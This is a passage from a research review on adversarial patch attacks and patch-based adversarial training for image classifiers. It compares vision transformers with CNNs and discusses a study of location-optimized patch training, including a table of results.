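The transformer figures may also be too high. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (CVPR 2024), Jain and Dutta argued that attacks overestimate the robustness of trained transformers. When the scores inside attention are large, rounding can reduce the gradients that pass through the softmax to zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow. Jain and Dutta rescale those scores before attacking. On a ViT-B/16 trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 61.1% to 58.0% when pixels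 could change by 8/255, and from 43.0% to 35.4% at 16/255.

The effect grew with the size of the allowed change, and a patch attacker can change pixels by any amount. DeiT-S's 21.4% under patches may therefore overstate its robustness more than the CNN figures do. The margin loss that Croce and Hein use prevents gradients from vanishing at the model's output, but not inside its attention layers. However, their attack reduced the undefended DeiT-S's accuracy to zero. Rescaling also alters the model slightly, which could explain part of the drop that Jain and Dutta measured, although clean accuracy barely changed. They tested their own models against patch attacks too, but their comparison with CNNs uses whole-image attacks.

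Architecture is only one of the choices that affect robustness to new attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) also considers pre-training and optimisation strategy. Croce and Hein did not systematically vary either one for their 2022 ranking under patches.

### CNNs trained on patches at one place

None of these comparisons involves training on patches, which could teach a model to resist them only at the positions it has seen. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, tested for this on a small CNN, ResNet-20. They used CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, both with 32-pixel-wide images, and an 8×8 patch. To avoid hiding the object, they kept the patch out of the central 10×10 pixels, which leaves 336 possible positions.

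They trained one model on patches at a fixed position near the top left corner and another on patches at random positions. For a third model, the attacker searched for a good position by trying a two-pixel move in each of the four directions at every step and keeping the one that raised the loss most. Half of each training batch was clean images. As a control, they trained a model on randomly placed patches of plain noise. The test attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps, compared with 25 in training, and were restarted many times. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, with a column for each position of the test patch.

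| Training patches | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, searched | Signs, fixed | Signs, random | Signs, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Random noise | 5.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 93.3 | 30.8 | 20.1 |
| Fixed place | 36.6 | 17.9 | 14.9 | 97.0 | 14.4 | 6.1 |
| Random places | 49.0 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 83.6 |
| Searched places | 72.1 | 60.4 | 54.9 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 89.4 |

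Protection learned at one place did not carry over well to others. On traffic signs, the model trained against patches at a fixed place kept 97% accuracy there but 14.4% at random places, less than half of what training on plain noise achieved. Even the undefended model did well at the fixed place, so testing only there would have been badly misleading. Training at random places gave much better protection everywhere.

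Rao and colleagues trained a CNN against patches at one location, and it learned to resist them mainly there, even though a CNN applies the same filters across the whole image. This gives less reason to expect that shared weights alone would protect a transformer from misaligned patches after training on aligned ones. The two cases are only loosely comparable, though, because aligned training would use 196 locations spread over the whole image.

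Searching for placements also takes computing time, which changes the recommendation. When Rao and colleagues limited every training attack to 50 passes through the network, the model trained with random placements kept 64.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the searched attack, compared with 43.5% for the model trained with the full search. The limit let the random-placement attacks run for 50 steps instead of 25, which alone raised accuracy from 36.7% to 64.3%. On traffic signs, training with a faster search that tries only one direction per step gave the highest accuracy, 89.6%, compared with 80.0% for random placements.

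Unlike whole-image adversarial training, patch training did not reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on clean images was 9.7% with ordinary training and 8.8% with searched patches, and on traffic signs it was 2.7% with both. The results don't cover patches in the middle of the image, where Gu and colleagues found ResNets weakest.

Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on a vision transformer, although a small test within a paper on another subject would be easy to miss. It is therefore still unknown whether a transformer trained on patches would resist them better than a CNN at positions not used in training.
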